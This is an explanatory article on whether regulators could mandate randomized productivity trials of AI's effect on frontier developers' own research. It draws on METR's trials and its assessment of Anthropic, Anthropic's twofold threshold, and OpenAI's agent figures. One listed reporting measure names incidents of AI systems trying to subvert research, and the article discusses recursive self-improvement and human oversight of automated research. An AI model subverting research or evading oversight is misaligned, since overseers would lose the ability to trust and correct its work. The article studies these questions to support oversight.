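# Could regulators require AI developers to run randomized trials of AI's effect on their own research?

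## What a productivity trial measures and what a mandate would require

In a randomized productivity trial, experimenters randomly decide whether people do a piece of work with an AI system or without one (or with a newer system or an older one). They then compare how long the work takes and how good it is.

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They use these systems to write code, run experiments and analyze results in the research that produces the next generation of AI. To measure how much this speeds up the work, a regulator could order developers to run regular productivity trials on their own staff. US law currently requires very little public disclosure on the subject, according to the think tank IFP, though several bills before Congress would add some reporting duties.

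### Why governments want to know

The main concern is that if AI speeds up AI research, harmful abilities will arrive sooner along with useful ones, and defenses may not keep up. For instance, a model that can help design a virus calls for safeguards on the model and for medical countermeasures, and IFP warns that faster research would leave less time to prepare them. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that institutions already take years to understand and respond to a new technology. They also see advantages in faster research and development (R&D), which would bring benefits sooner and could speed up work on safety. But they think safety research may be harder to accelerate than other research because its progress is harder to measure. They expect policymakers to face decisions such as whether to require a minimum of human involvement in AI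 research and where to set regulatory thresholds.

Some proposed limits would depend on those thresholds. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately "pacing" automated AI development. IFP favors a conditional version of pacing, in which someone would specify in advance which automated research activities carry severe risks. If a company passed the threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power to safer uses.

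Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, includes a similar threshold. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), meeting it requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and that the cause plausibly be AI rather than faster growth in computing power.

It is hard to tell whether the company has reached that point. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 reviewing company data and staff surveys and interviewing about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put progress at roughly twice its previous pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks,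 and is 1.4x once the calculation includes other companies' models. A limit set at 2x would fall in the middle of that range. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

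### How a trial works

METR has also run trials, though on programmers outside the AI companies. METR (2026) described one that began in August 2025, with 57 experienced open-source programmers and more than 800 of their tasks. The programmers submitted a written description of each task they intended to work on. A random draw then put the task in the AI-allowed or the AI-disallowed group (the trial's two "arms"). The programmers recorded their hours, and METR compared the average times of the two groups.

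The order of these steps matters because, if the programmers had known the condition before they chose a task, they could have saved the tasks that suit AI for when they were allowed to use it.

Completion time alone can mislead, because a person can finish sooner by doing less. Some of METR's participants said that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed between the two conditions. A trial therefore also needs to measure quality, ideally by having reviewers grade the work without knowing which arm it came from. To measure the effect of having AI available, the comparison has to count every task in the arm it was randomly assigned to, including AI-allowed tasks on which the programmer never opened an AI tool.

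In *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) recommend two further precautions. Experimenters should use a fixed version of the AI system throughout the trial, because an update would change what they are studying. They should also register their plan before they collect data, so that readers can tell planned analyses from those the experimenters chose after seeing the results.

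The random draw separates a trial from a company's ordinary usage statistics. Suppose a company has 20 engineers, and AI makes no difference to how fast any of them work. Ten finish a standard job in four hours, and the other ten need eight. The company lets them choose whether to use AI, and eight of the fast engineers do, but only two of the slow ones.

| Who decides | Group | Fast engineers | Slow engineers | Average time |
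|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineers | AI users | 8 | 2 | 4.8 hours |
| The engineers | Non-users | 2 | 8 | 7.2 hours |
| Chance (an even draw) | AI allowed | 5 | 5 | 6 hours |
| Chance (an even draw) | AI not allowed | 5 | 5 | 6 hours |

When the engineers choose whether to use AI, the AI users appear to work 1.5 times as fast as their colleagues, even though AI has contributed nothing to the gap. If the slow engineers had chosen AI instead, the same comparison would have made it look as though AI slowed them down. A coin toss is unrelated to skill, so it tends to spread fast and slow engineers evenly across the arms, and it does the same for experience, motivation and anything else nobody recorded. Choice also biases comparisons between tasks, because people are more likely to use AI on the tasks where it helps them most, as METR (2026) observed in a note on defining productivity gains.

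A random draw seldom comes out perfectly even, and in a small trial it can come out quite uneven. Researchers express the resulting uncertainty as a confidence interval, the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. They usually give 95% intervals, which means that if they could repeat a trial many times, about 95 in every 100 of the intervals would contain the true effect. Ten people in the August 2025 study had also taken part in METR's earlier trial, which had found that AI slowed programmers down. For these ten, METR now estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI allowed, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more, which includes both a large gain and a small loss. For the 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval about half as wide, from 15% less to 9% more. These intervals account only for chance in the draw. If the people or tasks in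 a trial differ from those left out, the estimate can be wrong by more than the interval suggests, and METR regards its own figures as unreliable for that reason.

A trial can randomize people, teams or periods such as weeks instead of tasks. A person would then work with AI on everything or on nothing for the length of the trial. Randomizing tasks lets the same person work under both conditions, so differences in skill largely cancel out. Randomizing people removes the temptation to hold certain tasks back, but METR expects it to put off more participants and to be worse at detecting an effect of a given size. Randomizing teams makes sense when colleagues share code and advice. Kelly and colleagues advise experimenters to choose what to randomize based on how one participant's condition could affect another's work.

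### Task speedup, researcher uplift and research acceleration

Public discussion of AI's effect on AI research mixes up three quantities.

Task speedup is the time a task takes in the comparison arm divided by the time it takes in the AI arm. If six hours become four, the speedup is 1.5x. The same change is a one-third reduction in time and a 50% increase in speed, so published percentages need careful reading.

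Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total useful output, across all parts of the job. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a Redwood Research post about a claim for one of Anthropic's models, illustrates what 4x uplift would mean. Anthropic's AI systems would be as valuable to it as having its staff work without AI but four times as fast, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. The post considers it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that level. Speeding up only one kind of task raises total output much less. In an example from METR, an engineer spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half writing code. If AI doubles only the coding speed, the same work still takes six hours. Gains in speed can also differ from gains in value, so a survey by METR (2026) asked technical workers separately how much faster AI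 made them and how much more valuable their work had become.

Research acceleration is the factor by which AI speeds up a whole company's progress. It depends on computing power as well as people, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. A researcher who thinks twice as fast may just wait longer for results. Doubling a company's pace would therefore take much more than a 2x researcher uplift. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, guesses about 3.5x, while Cotra estimates 4x to 9x, and more than that to sustain the faster pace.

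Published figures about Anthropic show how much these measures can differ. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the years before 2025, though Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the true productivity gain. Kwa used the same number to estimate researcher uplift from coding agents at around 2.5x, which others at METR dispute. Anthropic had said in April that AI was well short of doubling the overall pace of its progress. These figures could all be roughly right, since they measure different things.

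A trial directly measures only task speedup. Estimating researcher uplift also requires knowing how researchers divide their time and what the additional output is worth. Estimating research acceleration requires knowing how much progress depends on computing power as well. A company can't measure acceleration directly, because it would need a second copy of itself working without AI for comparison.

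### What a mandate would have to fix

An order to "run a randomized trial" would leave nearly everything undecided. The regulator would first have to decide who runs it. The developer has the staff, code and computers, but it also has a stake in the answer, and Chan and colleagues note that it could have reason to favor either result. A finding that people with AI far outperform AI alone could undercut a company's marketing of its AI agents, while the opposite finding could alarm the public about jobs or loss of control. An outside body such as METR, or a government office, could run the trial or check the company's work. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, to place staff inside frontier companies, though for general oversight rather than for trials in particular.

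The rule would also have to specify which staff and tasks the trial covers. Results may differ between volunteers and a random sample of researchers, and between routine coding and the design of experiments. If the government wants to know whether safety research is keeping up, the trial has to include enough safety researchers to report their results separately.

The measured speedup also depends on what the new model is compared with. If a task takes ten hours by hand, five with last year's model and four with this year's, the speedup from this year's model is 2.5x over no AI and 1.25x over the older model. A threshold like Anthropic's refers to the pace before AI contributed much, so a trial of new against old models would not directly show whether it had been met. Chan and colleagues instead propose comparing people alone, people working with AI, and AI alone. Including AI alone would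 help show whether human researchers still add anything.

How often a trial should be repeated depends on how fast the effect changes. According to Kwa, code output per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its earlier level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, but a yearly trial could miss a change that fast. Quarterly trials would have to be short, and each would take up staff time.

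Finally, someone has to decide who sees the result. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Chan and colleagues suggest that some measurements should go only to auditors or key officials. IFP generally prefers publication and urges companies to release figures on how far they have automated their research, but it advises against legally requiring them to do so. A mandate could give the regulator the full data and the public a summary that includes the confidence interval.

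Some people think regulators should require frontier developers to run randomized trials. Others think regulators should rely on the companies' own data and on outside assessors with access to it. The choice depends on whether developers can still form a comparison group now that AI is part of nearly all their work, which tasks could represent AI research, how to keep the arms of a trial separate inside one company, how large and costly a trial would have to be, and whether the law could compel a developer to run one.

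## The case for requiring randomized trials

Without trials, a regulator would have to judge AI's effect on research largely from employees' reports of their own productivity and from counts of their output, such as lines of code. The argument for requiring trials is that both can be badly misleading, and that nobody can tell by how much without a fair comparison of work done with and without AI.

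The strongest evidence is a trial METR ran in the first half of 2025. Programmers predicted how much AI would help them, did some tasks with it and some without, and then estimated how much it had helped. They thought AI had made them faster, but it had made them slower.

### How METR's 2025 trial worked

Most earlier trials of AI coding tools used prepared exercises. In one of them, programmers built a basic web server, and those with AI were 56% faster. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, point out that few programmers spend their days on such exercises, and that AI models have probably seen many similar ones in training. The researchers wanted to test AI on work that people would have done anyway.

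METR recruited 16 experienced developers from large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects were about ten years old and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. It decided against a bonus for each finished task because that could have tempted them to split up their work or lower their standards.

Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and broke larger jobs into pieces of two hours or less where possible. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI before a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on it.

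On AI-allowed tasks, the developers could use any AI tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. On the other tasks, they could use search engines but no generative AI. They chose the order of their tasks and submitted the finished code to their project's usual review. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

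The developers reported their own working time, including time spent on corrections after review but not the days spent waiting for a reviewer. Most also recorded their screens, which let the team check the reported hours and see whether anyone had broken the rules.

A simple comparison of the two averages would have exaggerated the result. AI-allowed tasks took 34% longer, but chance had put slightly harder tasks in that arm. By the developers' own forecasts, those tasks would have taken 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the tasks in the other arm. The team corrected for this with a regression, which estimates the effect of AI on tasks of equal expected length:

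log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast) + error

Here AI is 1 if the coin flip allowed AI for the task and 0 if not, and the forecast is the developer's estimate of the time the task would take without AI. β measures the effect of allowing AI. Because the equation uses logarithms, the percentage change in time is e^β − 1, so the β of about 0.17 in this trial corresponds to 19% more time. The developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so the assignment could not have influenced them. Including the forecasts also makes the estimate of β more precise, because much of the variation in time came from differences in task size.

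### What the trial found

Before the results were in, the team also asked outside experts to predict them.

| Source of the figure | Change in task time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

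METR found that a task that would have taken developers 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with AI allowed, though the developers believed it had taken 80. The 95% interval for the measured increase runs from 2% to 39%.

The developers misjudged how much AI helped overall, but they were not bad at estimating in general. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6 in both arms, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would be long. They also had some sense of where AI was more useful, since it did not slow them down on the tasks where they had expected it to save at least a third of the time.

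### Why AI slowed the developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five and evidence against six, but could not settle the other nine. They describe this analysis as suggestive, and much of it splits a small trial into smaller groups.

One of the five likely causes is overconfidence in AI. The developers were free to ignore the tools, so AI should not have slowed down anyone who could tell when using it took longer. They seem to have kept using it because they thought it was helping.

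Another is how well the developers knew their code. The slowdown was larger on tasks where they rated themselves as very experienced. By contrast, when one developer had to use a feature of the version-control software Git for the first time, AI saved an estimated three hours. The size and complexity of the projects probably also made the work harder for the models, as did knowledge that nobody had written down. For example, one developer knew that a certain line had to stay to handle an unusual case of compatibility with older versions, but had no easy way to tell the model about all such cases.

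The fifth likely cause is that the AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions they got in Cursor, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to the AI's code. To see how developers spent their time, the team had people label 143 hours of screen recordings at a resolution of about ten seconds. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it, and they were idle somewhat more often. *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* describes one way this can happen. The participant who wrote it would look at social media while the AI was working and stay there long after it had finished, though much less so during the trial.

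The six explanations that the team considers unlikely are all ways the trial's design or the choice of models could have caused the slowdown.

| Possible explanation | What the team examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar code editor | Developers who used similar editors in both arms | 24% slower with AI |
| Broken rules or little use of AI | Screen recordings of 54 no-AI and 44 AI-allowed tasks | AI use in 3 of the no-AI tasks; none in 16% of the AI-allowed tasks |
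| Unfinished tasks | Developers who had not failed to complete any assigned task | 21% slower with AI |
| Inaccurate time reports | Length of the screen recordings | 25% slower, against 24% by reported time for the same tasks |
| Choice of statistical method | Four other ways to calculate the effect | Similar slowdowns |
| Outdated models | Models used in the recordings | Mostly the best available at the time |

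Some of the nine unsettled explanations raise doubts about what completion time measures. Sixty-nine percent of the developers kept using Cursor after the trial. If AI made the work less tiring, they may have been glad to work more slowly, which a comparison of hours would count only as a loss. Developers may also have done more on each task with AI, such as adding tests they would otherwise have skipped. However, those who said their tasks had grown were slowed down less than the others, the opposite of what one would expect if the extra work had caused the slowdown.

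### Objections to the trial

The study had a small sample of 16 developers, who each contributed between 2 and 28 tasks. Recht (2025) objects to calling it a randomized controlled trial because the same developers worked under both conditions, with no separate control group. Recht also distrusts the error bars.

The trial did have a control group, because a coin flip decided which tasks allowed AI. Steve Newman, whom the team thanks for reviewing the paper, wrote in the newsletter Second Thoughts that the trial was about as rigorous as such a study can be. But tasks by the same person tend to resemble one another, and the published interval treats all 246 as independent. The team also ran a regression with a separate baseline for each developer and found a similar slowdown. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence about these 16 people, but it is much weaker evidence about programmers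 in general, and would be even if each of the 16 had done many more tasks.

Other critics blamed a lack of practice. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Willison argued in a blog post that AI coding tools take much longer to master than most people expect, and that the trial mainly measured people who were still learning. Nate Rush, one of the trial's authors, replied that earlier studies had found speedups among developers who were no more experienced with their tools. More than 90% of the developers in the trial had experience prompting AI models. Most outside reviewers had considered that the important skill before they knew the result. The expert forecasters also knew how experienced the developers were and still expected a large speedup.

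The trial did not settle whether practice with AI tools makes developers faster. Developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as those who had not, and leaving out each person's first eight AI-allowed tasks made little difference. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience did get faster with AI. But according to *Reading the METR Productivity Study (2026)*, the team later learned that a second developer, who had been slower with AI, had underreported more than 100 hours of experience. With both included, the estimated speedup for experienced users fell from about 25% to about zero. Rush accepted that some skills might appear only after hundreds of hours of use, and the trial could not show whether they do.

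Rush also pointed out that long experience with AI could make people worse at working without it. A trial would then find a larger speedup even if AI had become no more useful. This problem would be worse in any trial inside an AI company, where staff use AI all day.

Becker and colleagues agree with their critics that the programmers knew the code unusually well. They say their results are compatible with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. They make no claim about most programmers, other occupations or later AI systems. Staff at AI companies work on large codebases they know well and also write a lot of new code for experiments, so the trial would have been an uncertain guide to their work even in 2025.

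### What remains valid

The slowdown applies to the AI tools of early 2025, not to today's. By February 2026 METR thought it likely that AI was helping developers more than it had a year earlier, but it could not tell how much more from its repeat of the trial, because so many developers now refused to work without AI. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025.

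The gap between what developers believed and what the trial measured is a more durable result than the slowdown. METR (2025) considered making it the main finding, under the heading "Developers Overestimate Speedup," because the evidence for it was stronger and it seemed more likely to hold elsewhere. Even if the true effect was at the favorable end of the interval, with AI making tasks take only 2% longer, developers who believed they had saved 20% were wrong by 22 percentage points. METR still led with the slowdown because it was a real effect that the trial had measured.

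We don't know how large the gap between people's estimates of AI's effect and its actual effect is today. To METR's knowledge, the 2025 trial is the only study that measured both for the same people and the same quantity. In early 2026 METR surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported a median speedup of about three times from AI. When asked about the value of their work, they gave median increases between 1.4x and 2x depending on the wording, although METR had designed two of the questions to produce the same answer. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest figures of any group. METR also examined seven people who had reported gains of 10x or more on at least two questions. It could see the public output of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

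Errors of this kind could lead a regulator to misjudge whether a company has crossed a threshold. In March 2026 Anthropic's staff reported a median uplift of 4x, according to Kwa, which is above the 3.5x or so that Kwa thinks would double a company's pace. The developers in the 2025 trial overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (1.25 divided by 0.84). If Anthropic's staff did the same, their true uplift would be about 2.7x, too low to double the company's pace by Kwa's estimate. The 2025 error may not apply to different people using much better tools, and the trial measured task time while Anthropic asked about output. Still, a regulator with only the survey would not know whether the company had crossed the threshold.

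### Why counting output does not solve the problem

A company could avoid relying on opinions by counting what its staff produce. Several earlier studies of AI coding tools counted lines of code or the changes that programmers submitted. Becker and colleagues object that these counts can rise without any gain in productivity, because AI may write longer code that does the same thing and programmers may divide the same work into more pieces.

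Their own trial shows how this could mislead. Developers wrote 47% more code relative to the expected length of the tasks when they could use AI, even though they took longer to finish. Anyone counting lines would have concluded that AI had made the developers more productive. The 47% figure is imprecise, and a difference that large could have arisen by chance. Kwa later compared the amount of code per finished task for ten of the developers and found that it was between 1.22 and 2.57 times as large with AI allowed.

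This matters for the researcher uplift that Kwa derived from Anthropic's eightfold increase in code. The calculation uses a standard formula from economics, which assumes that code and all other work contribute to research in proportion to the time that people spent on each before AI. If coding took half their time, and AI has not changed the rest of their work, then:

uplift = (increase in code output)^0.5 = √8 ≈ 2.8

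Kwa then considers the case where AI-written code at Anthropic is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, a rough central estimate from the 2025 trial. The real increase in code would then be about 4.4x instead of 8x, and the same formula would give an uplift of 2.1x. A more detailed version, where AI speeds up important code less than routine code, gives an uplift between 1.84x and 2.08x.

Kwa thinks the true figure is probably higher. Code output per person at Anthropic more than tripled after late 2025, when AI was already writing most of the code, so longer code can't explain most of that increase. But people also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand, which adds to the count but may contribute little to research. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that diagrams how all the tasks in a project depend on one another.

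A trial largely avoids these problems because it compares how long tasks take, regardless of how many lines of code they produce, and participants describe the tasks before the random draw. It can also show how inaccurate a simpler measure is. Kwa could estimate how much AI inflates the amount of code only because the developers' tasks were randomly assigned to allow AI or not.

### Who favors such trials

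Chan and colleagues list 14 ways to track the automation of AI research, including a trial comparing people, AI and the two together (Metric #2). Unlike METR's trial, it would use tasks from standard tests of AI ability rather than from the participants' own work. The experimenters would also decide in advance how people and AI work together, for instance by letting people review the AI's output or take over part of a task.

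If the AI systems did best on their own, it would suggest that companies could automate more of their research. If people working with AI did best, and the trial's rules had them mainly supervise it, the result would show that human oversight improves the work. It would provide little evidence about oversight if the people and the AI worked side by side on separate parts.

Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of this metric as moderate. Skilled researchers are expensive to recruit, and someone has to design the rules of cooperation and run all the groups on matching tasks. Adding a group of AI systems costs little if data on human performance already exist. They also see limits to what the results would mean. Test tasks tend to have clearer goals and shorter deadlines than real research. The participants would change from one trial to the next, which makes it hard to follow a trend. The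 gap between groups would depend on the participants' expertise and on the tasks, since long, vaguely defined problems favor people working with AI, while well-defined ones favor AI alone. A company that chose its own tasks could therefore influence the result.

They propose the metric as something for companies to track voluntarily. Its main use would be to show whether AI is speeding up safety research as much as research on new capabilities. For that purpose they recommend tests of AI systems and staff surveys as the most straightforward options, and say that trials need "significantly more effort." They also suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, and name four measures that companies could report:

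- how far AI takes part in high-stakes decisions
- incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert research
- how the company divides its computing power among research activities
- computing costs as a share of research spending

Trials are not on that list.

After its 2026 survey, METR recommended that AI companies run better surveys of their own, asking about value instead of speed and preferably questioning managers or productivity researchers. It described trials as carefully controlled but very expensive, and expects them to become more expensive as work without AI takes longer relative to work with it. METR still plans to run experiments itself, and is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay.

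The people who have done most to develop these trials have not called for a law requiring them. The case for such a law is that a company that runs a trial voluntarily can keep an unwelcome result to itself. Chan and colleagues expect companies to report ordinary AI tests selectively, publicizing strong results and possibly omitting weak ones. The 2025 result was awkward for METR because it seemed to conflict with the organization's earlier findings about what AI could do. METR said that as an independent nonprofit it was free to publish such results without having to think about profits or intellectual property, a freedom that a developer's own research staff do not have.

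A trial also slows part of a company's research while some staff work without AI. If only one developer ran a trial, it would lose ground to its competitors, but a legal requirement could place a similar burden on all of them. The requirement could also make them use the same trial design, so a regulator could compare the results.

Regulators could require randomized trials in addition to surveys and code counts. A company could collect survey answers and code counts from all its researchers every few months, and occasionally run a trial with a random sample of them. If the people in the sample reported a speedup of 3x and the trial measured 2x, the regulator could estimate how much to discount the wider survey. The company would have to repeat the trial regularly, because how much people misjudge AI's effect on their speed could change as quickly as the tools do.

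## The case for company data and outside assessors instead

Regulators could instead rely on records that AI companies already keep. Anthropic and OpenAI track how much their researchers use AI and how well each new model scores on standard tests. These records cover the whole company, including people who would refuse to give up AI for a trial. Producing them doesn't slow anyone's work, and the company can update them every month. Until June 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) ran for fewer hours than its researchers worked. By mid-August, they ran for about three times as many hours as the researchers worked. A trial that started in May might not have had results by then.

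Company data can also come closer to what governments want to know, which is how fast a whole company is progressing. A trial measures only how long particular tasks take. Test scores for successive models track the company's progress more directly, but they don't show whether AI caused it, and the company controls who sees them.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how much an outside body can learn from such data. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI usage. The work took less than 30 person-weeks, and nobody at Anthropic had to stop using AI. METR accepted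 no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

The main public evidence is a score called AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI designed to combine the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests of AI ability. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

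The interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is. Brinsa explains that it reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the choice of which models to include. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed. Other assumptions account for the range from 1.1 to 2.9 mentioned earlier, and most fit the data about equally well.

Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The newest models also already solve most of the tasks in Anthropic's tests, so the scores are becoming less useful for distinguishing between models.

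After weighing the benchmark trend along with everything else they had seen, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on tasks with clear goals. They said a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

Access to unreleased models affected this conclusion. Their scores make a lasting change in pace more plausible, and they raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only the public models could argue that Anthropic had made a single leap with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old pace. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Anthropic also told METR when each model had become available to most of its employees, which can be well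 before the public hears of it.

The interviews provided information that benchmarks could not. AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, but researchers described early signs that this might change. According to Lorica, METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

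### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. One way to define such a share is:

AI's share = (actual pace − pace without AI) / (actual pace − earlier pace)

Suppose Anthropic's earlier pace was 1 and its pace today is 2. If hiring and other changes alone would have raised it to 1.2, AI's share of the increase is (2 − 1.2) / (2 − 1), or 80%. If they would have raised it to 1.8, AI's share is only 20%. The benchmark scores would be the same in both cases, because they show the earlier pace and the actual pace but not what the pace would have been without AI. METR (2026) similarly argued in July that working out how much of a rise in progress comes from AI requires estimating what everything else contributed.

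In a trial, the comparison arm supplies the missing figure, at least for the tasks in the trial. METR had to rely on judgment instead. It was confident that progress had not sped up because of faster growth in the computing power used for training. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large role when progress first sped up in late 2025, but that AI explained most of the faster pace by October 2026.

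Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI. In interviews, one researcher said that coding up an idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never happened, and that AI now let people test many more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup.

METR also looked at informal Slack polls in which the company's employees voted with emoji. In October, they said that the most capable internal model made them, on average, about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

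Cotra thinks the polls fit METR's conclusion surprisingly well. Better models come from more computing power and better training methods. To double overall progress through methods alone, researchers would have to improve the methods perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Testing ideas takes computing power as well as researchers' time. If the two matter equally, researcher uplift has to be the square of that speedup, which gives Cotra's range of 4x to 9x. Researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that the uplift needed by now is about 10x, close to the 12x that employees reported.

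This agreement only weakly supports the claim that AI caused the acceleration. Cotra's calculation assumes that AI doubled the company's pace, which is the point in question. It also depends heavily on how much computing power matters. By Kwa's lower estimate of about 3.5x, a true uplift of 12x should have produced far more than a doubling. METR's 2025 trial also showed how badly people can misjudge their own speed.

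METR may have had better reasons for its 80% figure, but according to Cotra, Anthropic redacted them. METR could only list the kinds of evidence it was not allowed to describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details.

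A regulator who could see the redacted evidence would be better placed than the public to settle the question, but still might not be able to. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

Outside assessors are also less independent when they need a company's permission. Halfway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities research. METR noted that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic before or during the work and turned it down, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's contributions. A law that gave assessors a right of access would reduce this dependence.

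### The dispute over the twofold threshold

These uncertainties matter because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses a twofold threshold. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2."

According to Brinsa, the confidential version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used the confidential figures to calculate the acceleration implied by one of the company's leading indicators, and got 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

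METR's companion review found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic has since written in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concludes from METR's figures and the policy's wording that it already has.

No measurement of this kind can distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's interval for the benchmark trend alone runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so a company in Anthropic's position could defend a figure above or below 2. The policy's wording also accounts for part of the disagreement. Its baseline is the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, while METR's 1.9 uses the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025. METR warned that Anthropic's progress had been relatively slow for a time before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger. The ratio would be lower if the baseline were a faster period.

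A trial would not resolve this, because it cannot show how fast Anthropic was progressing in 2024. It could help establish the cause, which is the other half of the threshold. But the policy only requires AI to be a plausible cause, and METR's assessment may be enough to show that without a trial.

The episode is a good argument for outside review. Without METR, the public would have known that Anthropic put its acceleration below two, but not how close to two its private estimate was.

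### OpenAI's figures on its own research

On some of these points, OpenAI has published more of its own figures than Anthropic let METR publish. OpenAI also says that companies should have to track their progress toward self-improving AI in public. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives figures for how long its agents run, how often they succeed and how many experiments its researchers conduct. These figures describe real changes in how people work, but they don't measure how much faster research has become.

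The best-known figure is that by mid-August OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, so if a researcher works for eight hours and keeps four agents running for a little over six hours each, the agents have run for about 25 hours, or 3.1 workdays. The figure doesn't measure output, because an agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach counts the same as one that spends eight hours fixing an important bug. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, nevertheless described it as more than three days of research output per human day. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* says it shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

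OpenAI had an AI system review the tasks that researchers gave to agents, judge whether the agents had succeeded and estimate how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human stepped in at least once.

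*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November, agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. Such differences could help a regulator see which parts of research are closest to automation.

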